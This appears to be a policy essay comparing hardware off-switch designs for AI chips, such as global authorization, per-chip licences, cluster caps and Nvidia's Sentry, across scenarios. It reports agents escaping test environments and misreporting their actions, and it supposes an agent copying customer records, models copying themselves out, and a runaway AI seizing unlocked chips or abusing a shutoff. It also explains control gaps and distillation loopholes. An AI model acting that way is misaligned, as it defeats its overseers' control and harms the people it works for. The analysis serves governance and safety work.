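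Building the switch in advance could still limit abuse. Governments could agree on signatories, voting rules and exemptions before a crisis, instead of giving emergency powers to whoever was in charge during one. Aarne and Petrie add that if major governments decide AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they will probably control it anyway, and shared hardware could make that control more open and less intrusive. Alexander argues that power could also become concentrated without Plan A, because a single company or government might win the race and dominate everyone else.

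The opposing argument is that an emergency switch could stay in use after the emergency ends. Barnett and Scher think a halt might require decades of research before it could safely end, and the people running it would have power over the world's computing throughout. Buterin proposes a pause of only one or two years, but a signatory could keep extending it by not signing. He warns in *d/acc* that centralized authorities are often the source of danger themselves.

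The signatories' power would fade if manufacturers stopped building locks into new chips, since old chips lose their value for frontier work within about four years. Governments could therefore limit how long this power lasts by requiring a new vote before each generation of chips received the lock. A dictatorship that controlled the factories could ignore the requirement, but elsewhere officials would have to keep justifying the system.

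## Which risks each design could address

The acceptable risk of abuse depends on what a design could prevent. The designs differ most clearly in specific emergencies, such as alarming behaviour at several laboratories or a single AI agent exceeding its instructions.

### Warning signs at several laboratories

Suppose three laboratories report in the same week that their newest models have tried to copy themselves to outside computers. Something similar has already happened. Nvidia (2026) noted when announcing a safety product in September that several leading laboratories had reported AI agents breaking out of test environments and reaching systems that should have been off limits. Some of the agents misreported what they had done.

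None of the chip designs would detect this behaviour. Researchers have to notice it and then convince rivals that it happened. Without proof, other countries might think a laboratory was trying to scare them into slowing down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that verifiable records could help, because the laboratory could use them to prove that an incident occurred during training or testing.

If convinced they should act, the signatories of a global authorization could stop all covered chips within about a week by withholding the next signature. Per-chip licences could work faster. Petrie's embedded off-switch renews licences twice a day, so an authorizer could stop every chip in about 12 hours, though the firmware version would take a week or more.

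The authorizer could also stop only the three laboratories' chips, which would cause much less disruption. But if the same fault appears in three places at once, it may come from a method the whole industry uses. A global stop is most useful when nobody knows which systems are safe.

A cluster cap would have little effect because the models are already trained and can run inside the capped groups. A lower cap would slow the training of their successors. Usage reports would show which other companies had recently completed training runs of a similar size.

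### One developer over the limit

Suppose the major powers have agreed on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run. A developer with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reaches the limit in 29 days and keeps going. If developers report their usage monthly, the regulator might learn of the violation only after it has happened. Attestation would reveal that the developer couldn't produce a valid certificate, but it wouldn't stop the run.

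With per-chip licences, the regulator could stop this developer without stopping others. If the regulator refused renewal when the run reached the limit, weekly licences would still allow up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ more FLOP, taking the total up to 24% over the limit. Licences lasting 12 hours would reduce the excess to less than 2%. FlexHEG could stop the run when it reached the limit.

Withholding a global authorization could also stop the run, but it would stop everyone else's work as well. Governments would be very reluctant to shut down the world's AI services to discipline one company, and the company would know this. A cluster cap would slow the run but wouldn't reveal that the run had passed the limit.

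### A state's secret project

Global authorization might do little to stop a state that moves 100,000 chips to an undeclared data centre, because the public signature works on hidden chips as well as declared ones. The hidden chips would stop only if the signatories stopped everyone's chips. With per-chip licences, the authorizer can refuse any chip whose location or owner it can't confirm. A cluster cap built into the chips would still apply at the secret site, but the state could use training methods that need less communication between chips. None of these measures would restrain chips without locks, which a state planning such a project would try to obtain.

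Reports and attestations cover only the sites a state declares. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could let some of its chips "go missing" and deny responsibility when they ended up in its own secret data centre. This excuse is believable only if chips regularly go missing. Better tracking would therefore make a secret project riskier even if it didn't lead inspectors to the site. Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to search for violations, as they do with nuclear weapons.

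### A dangerous model on many small systems

A thief might publish a dangerous model's parameters, or the model might copy itself out of the laboratory. Thousands of people could soon run it on their own machines. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its parameters are public.

Many of these machines would be outside every scheme described so far. At four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The largest Llama 3 model would need nine such cards. Buterin exempts consumer hardware, and Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably exempt it too. They acknowledge that the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips for AI work. But they expect small collections of cards to be useful mainly for running and adapting models, and they think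 recalling cards already sold would be impractical.

A global stop would at least keep copies of the model off data-centre chips, which would limit how far it could spread. But it would also shut down the AI systems defenders were using to find and repair software flaws. An authorizer that issued licences chip by chip could keep the defenders' systems running. A cap on cluster size would not stop the copies, because each one needs only a few chips.

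Granular hardware limits could be more useful before a model leaks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEG processors could prevent a model's parameters from moving to any device outside an approved group. After a leak, the response would depend mostly on other measures. Barnett and Scher compare shutting down an escaped AI to fighting a computer worm, and suggest checking customers' identities and using tools that detect AI-written text. They leave open how widely AI could spread before an Off Switch became infeasible.

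### An agent that exceeds its instructions

An AI agent is typically a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries it out by running code or using other tools. Suppose a company tells an agent to speed up a database, and the agent finds a password and starts copying customer records. A global authorization might take a week to stop it, and at 100 tokens a second the agent could produce 60 million tokens in that time. Stopping it by refusing the chip's next licence could take half a day and would interrupt everyone else using that chip. A cluster cap wouldn't affect the agent, and usage reports would probably show only ordinary inference.

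Nvidia's Sentry, part of the safety product announced in September, is a much more precise control. It runs on the BlueField-4, a network processor separate from the one that runs the agent. In Nvidia's newest systems, all traffic between the agent and its model has to pass through this processor. A second layer of software, OpenShell, confines the agent to an isolated environment where it can use only the files and tools its owner has approved. On 1 December, Nvidia listed IBM, Palantir and eight other companies as OpenShell adopters.

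According to an October post by Nvidia (2026), one component of Sentry, DOCA Tower, decrypts the agent's traffic and compares each request with the owner's rules. Another, DOCA Argus, reads the memory of the agent's environment to check that it is running approved, unaltered software. Specialised AI models look for gradual changes in the agent's behaviour. Nvidia says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation and keeps tamper-evident records for investigators.

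An agent cut off from its model can't choose new actions, but programs it has already started on other computers could keep running. Sentry also depends on good rules. If the owner allows an agent to send email, a harmful message may look much like a permitted one. Lacsina, in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, calls Sentry a safety net rather than a universal off switch and notes that it can't prevent every harmful behaviour.

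The owner decides whether to install Sentry and what to forbid, so it wouldn't restrain a company that wanted its agents to break the law. That is also why Nvidia can sell it while opposing government-controlled kill switches. But Petrie and Aarne thought the network card was the most promising place for flexHEG's guarantee processor, and Nvidia has now put an independent monitor there for commercial reasons. A regulator would need to add protection against the owner and a way to monitor the traffic between AI chips that bypasses the card.

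The table compares the designs, with Sentry added.

| Design | Warnings at several laboratories | Developer over the limit | Secret state project | Model on many small systems | Agent exceeding instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global authorization | Stops all covered chips in about a week | Stops the run, and everyone else's work | Stops hidden chips with working locks, but only in a pause | Misses consumer hardware | Too slow and too broad |
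| Per-chip licence | Stops all or some owners in half a day to several weeks | Stops that developer alone | Stops chips the authorizer refuses | Misses consumer hardware | Stops the whole chip, hours or days later |
| Cluster cap | Slows new training | Slows the run | Slows the run if the cap is in the chip | No effect | No effect |
| Usage reporting | Shows who has trained similar models | Detects it at the next report | Misses undeclared chips | Misses it | Probably shows ordinary use |
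| Workload attestation | Makes the warning believable | Leaves the developer without a certificate | Covers declared sites only | No effect after the leak | Records which software ran |
| Sentry | Isolates single agents | No effect | No effect | No effect outside its own servers | Isolates the agent in milliseconds |

### What limits on training miss

Cluster caps and FLOP limits would address only the dangerous abilities that come from large training runs. Ansari reviews several ways a developer can obtain such abilities without a large run.

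A user can get more out of a model by using more computation when it answers. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts, and its user can recognise a success. With 59 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so if each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, the largest Llama 3 model would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for all 59, or about one two-millionth of the European training threshold.

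Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, also takes little computation. Ansari cites an estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. For the largest Llama 3 model, 1% is 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A single group of 256 H100s could do this in about six weeks without exceeding a cluster cap. Long reinforcement learning runs can take much more computation, so a limit could still affect the most ambitious further training.

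Distillation trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, including those three. According to their joint advisory (2026), distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and substantially reduces the time and money they need to train a frontier model.

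Anthropic is a competitor of the companies it accuses, and the agencies have an interest in defending American technology. But the arithmetic shows why distillation is a problem for limits on training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, a developer would have 16 billion tokens of training text. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 405-billion-parameter model on this text would take:

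6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

This is about a thousandth of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model, and 256 H100s could do it in less than five days. The developer would still need a good model to start with, and copying answers may not transfer all of the stronger model's abilities.

Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy, so a limit that everyone obeyed would restrict what others could learn this way. The limit is easier to get around if it applies only to released models. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a product below the threshold.

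In 2025 Aarne and Petrie expected companies to become less willing to train forbidden models for internal use as training costs rose, because they couldn't recover the cost by selling access. But a company could also recover it by using the model to speed up its own research. Internal models can be dangerous too. The breakouts Nvidia described happened during tests, when rules about public release might not yet have applied.

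Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on training computation over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then after two years a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Aarne and Petrie add that a state with more chips could use its spare computing power to run AI research assistants, find better algorithms sooner, and pull further ahead while obeying the training limit. They suggest capping the total number of chips in data centres, which governments could check through supply-chain tracking alone.

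Ansari cites a warning that lowering the training limit enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. Ansari also found no comprehensive proposal for governing the computation used in inference.

A global authorization avoids most of these loopholes while the signatories withhold it. Inference, fine-tuning and internal research all stop on covered chips, so the stronger models there no longer produce answers to copy. But it doesn't restrict any of these activities before a pause.

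### Whether a 10- to 100-fold cut could decide a contest

Buterin argues in *d/acc* that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could easily decide whether a runaway superintelligent AI wins or loses "a fast-paced battle" against the people trying to stop it. He points to AI's dependence on computing power, which is a good reason to think a cut would weaken an AI but doesn't show who would win.

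His claim is most convincing if the AI still needs a lot of computation to win, perhaps to train a more capable successor. A job that takes a month on all the world's chips would take 10 months on a tenth of them and more than eight years on a hundredth. Even if only half of that month depended on computing, cutting the number of chips a hundredfold would stretch the job to about four years.

An AI that already has the abilities it needs would be harder to stop. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the 1% left after a hundredfold cut could hold nearly 20,000 copies of a model the size of the largest Llama 3, and each copy could work on many tasks at once. That many copies might be plenty for a campaign of hacking or persuasion.

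A global shutoff could also hurt the defenders more than the runaway AI. Suppose the runaway AI uses 5% of the world's computing power and the defenders' AI systems use 20%. If the runaway AI can move to the 1% without locks, it loses four-fifths of its computing power and the defenders lose all of theirs. An AI that expected a shutoff would have a reason to take over unlocked chips first. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could abuse an Off Switch to shut down other AI systems.

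The biggest weakness of Buterin's lock is timing. The signatories need time to agree, and the chips may then run for up to another week, so the lock would be least reliable in the fast battle he describes. It looks more useful if governments act on early warning signs, as he proposes elsewhere in the essay.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice between a cluster cap and a global pause depends on the level of danger. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units. A global pause costs 100 units and averts 80% of the expected loss, while a cluster cap costs 5 and averts 20%. If *p* is the chance of disaster when nobody acts, the net benefits are:

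Cluster cap: 200*p* − 5

Global pause: 800*p* − 100

The cap is better than doing nothing when *p*, the chance of disaster, is above 2.5%. The pause is better than doing nothing above 12.5%, but better than the cap only above about 16%. At a 10% chance of disaster, the cap gains 15 units and the pause loses 20. At 30%, the cap gains 55 and the pause gains 140.

These results are sensitive to whether people evade the cap and whether leaders are willing to use the pause.

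| Assumption | Cap pays above | Pause beats cap above |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| Developers evade the cap, so it averts only 5% | 10% | 12.7% |
| Leaders use the pause only half the time | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Leaders start the pause late, so it averts only 40% at full cost | 2.5% | 47.5% |

Evasion quickly makes the cap a poor choice. If the cap averts less than 4% of the loss, it is not the best option at any level of danger. Delay weakens the case for a pause even more, because the world bears the full burden of the pause for half the protection. If building the switch also added 30 units of expected harm from abuse, through extortion and wrongful stops, the pause would beat the cap only when the level of danger was above about 21%.

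The calculation so far treats the pause as something to start now, but governments could build the switch and wait for evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious warning. After a warning the chance of disaster is 41%, and without one it is 1%, which gives 5% overall. An immediate pause would lose 60 units on average, and a cap would gain 5. A switch that leaders used only after a warning would gain:

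0.1 × (800 × 0.41 − 100) ≈ 23 units

This excludes the cost of building the switch. More than half of these pauses would follow false alarms, but the pauses would still be worthwhile on average. With these numbers, governments should accept up to seven false alarms for each real alarm. Even if leaders acted on only half of the warnings, the switch would gain about 11 units. This supports Buterin's view that the ability to pause is valuable in itself, as long as warnings come early enough.

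### Stopping in stages

Barnett and Scher suggest that an Off Switch could have several levels that stop different activities or last different lengths of time. They divide a halt into an emergency response, a short pause of months to years, and a moratorium that could last much longer. They also ask whether a first version could work in the United States alone.

A staged response using these controls could begin with Sentry isolating one agent. If the problem turned out to be in the model, a regulator could refuse licences to its developer. Governments could then halt all training above a threshold, and stop every covered chip only if the danger continued. Sentry's owner could take the first step alone, but a worldwide halt would need international agreement.

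A global authorization has no setting between on and off, but signatories could create one by varying how long each permission lasts. A weekly message that allowed 17 hours of work would cut everyone's available computing power by 90%. A hospital could use its hours during the day, and a bank could use its own at night. But a developer could also use its hours to continue a dangerous training run at a tenth of the normal speed.

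Intermediate steps could reduce hesitation because they cost less. If a halt to large training runs cost 30 of the invented units and averted 50% of the loss, it would be the best choice when the chance of disaster was between about 8% and 23%. Without that option, leaders in this range would have to choose between a weak cap and a very expensive pause.

But stages also take time. If governments needed a week to agree on each step after Sentry and another week to see whether it had worked, they wouldn't start discussing a global stop for four weeks. They could avoid some of this delay by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify going straight to the last step. That will be difficult because, as Barnett and Scher observe, evidence of AI risk that convinces some people often doesn't convince others.
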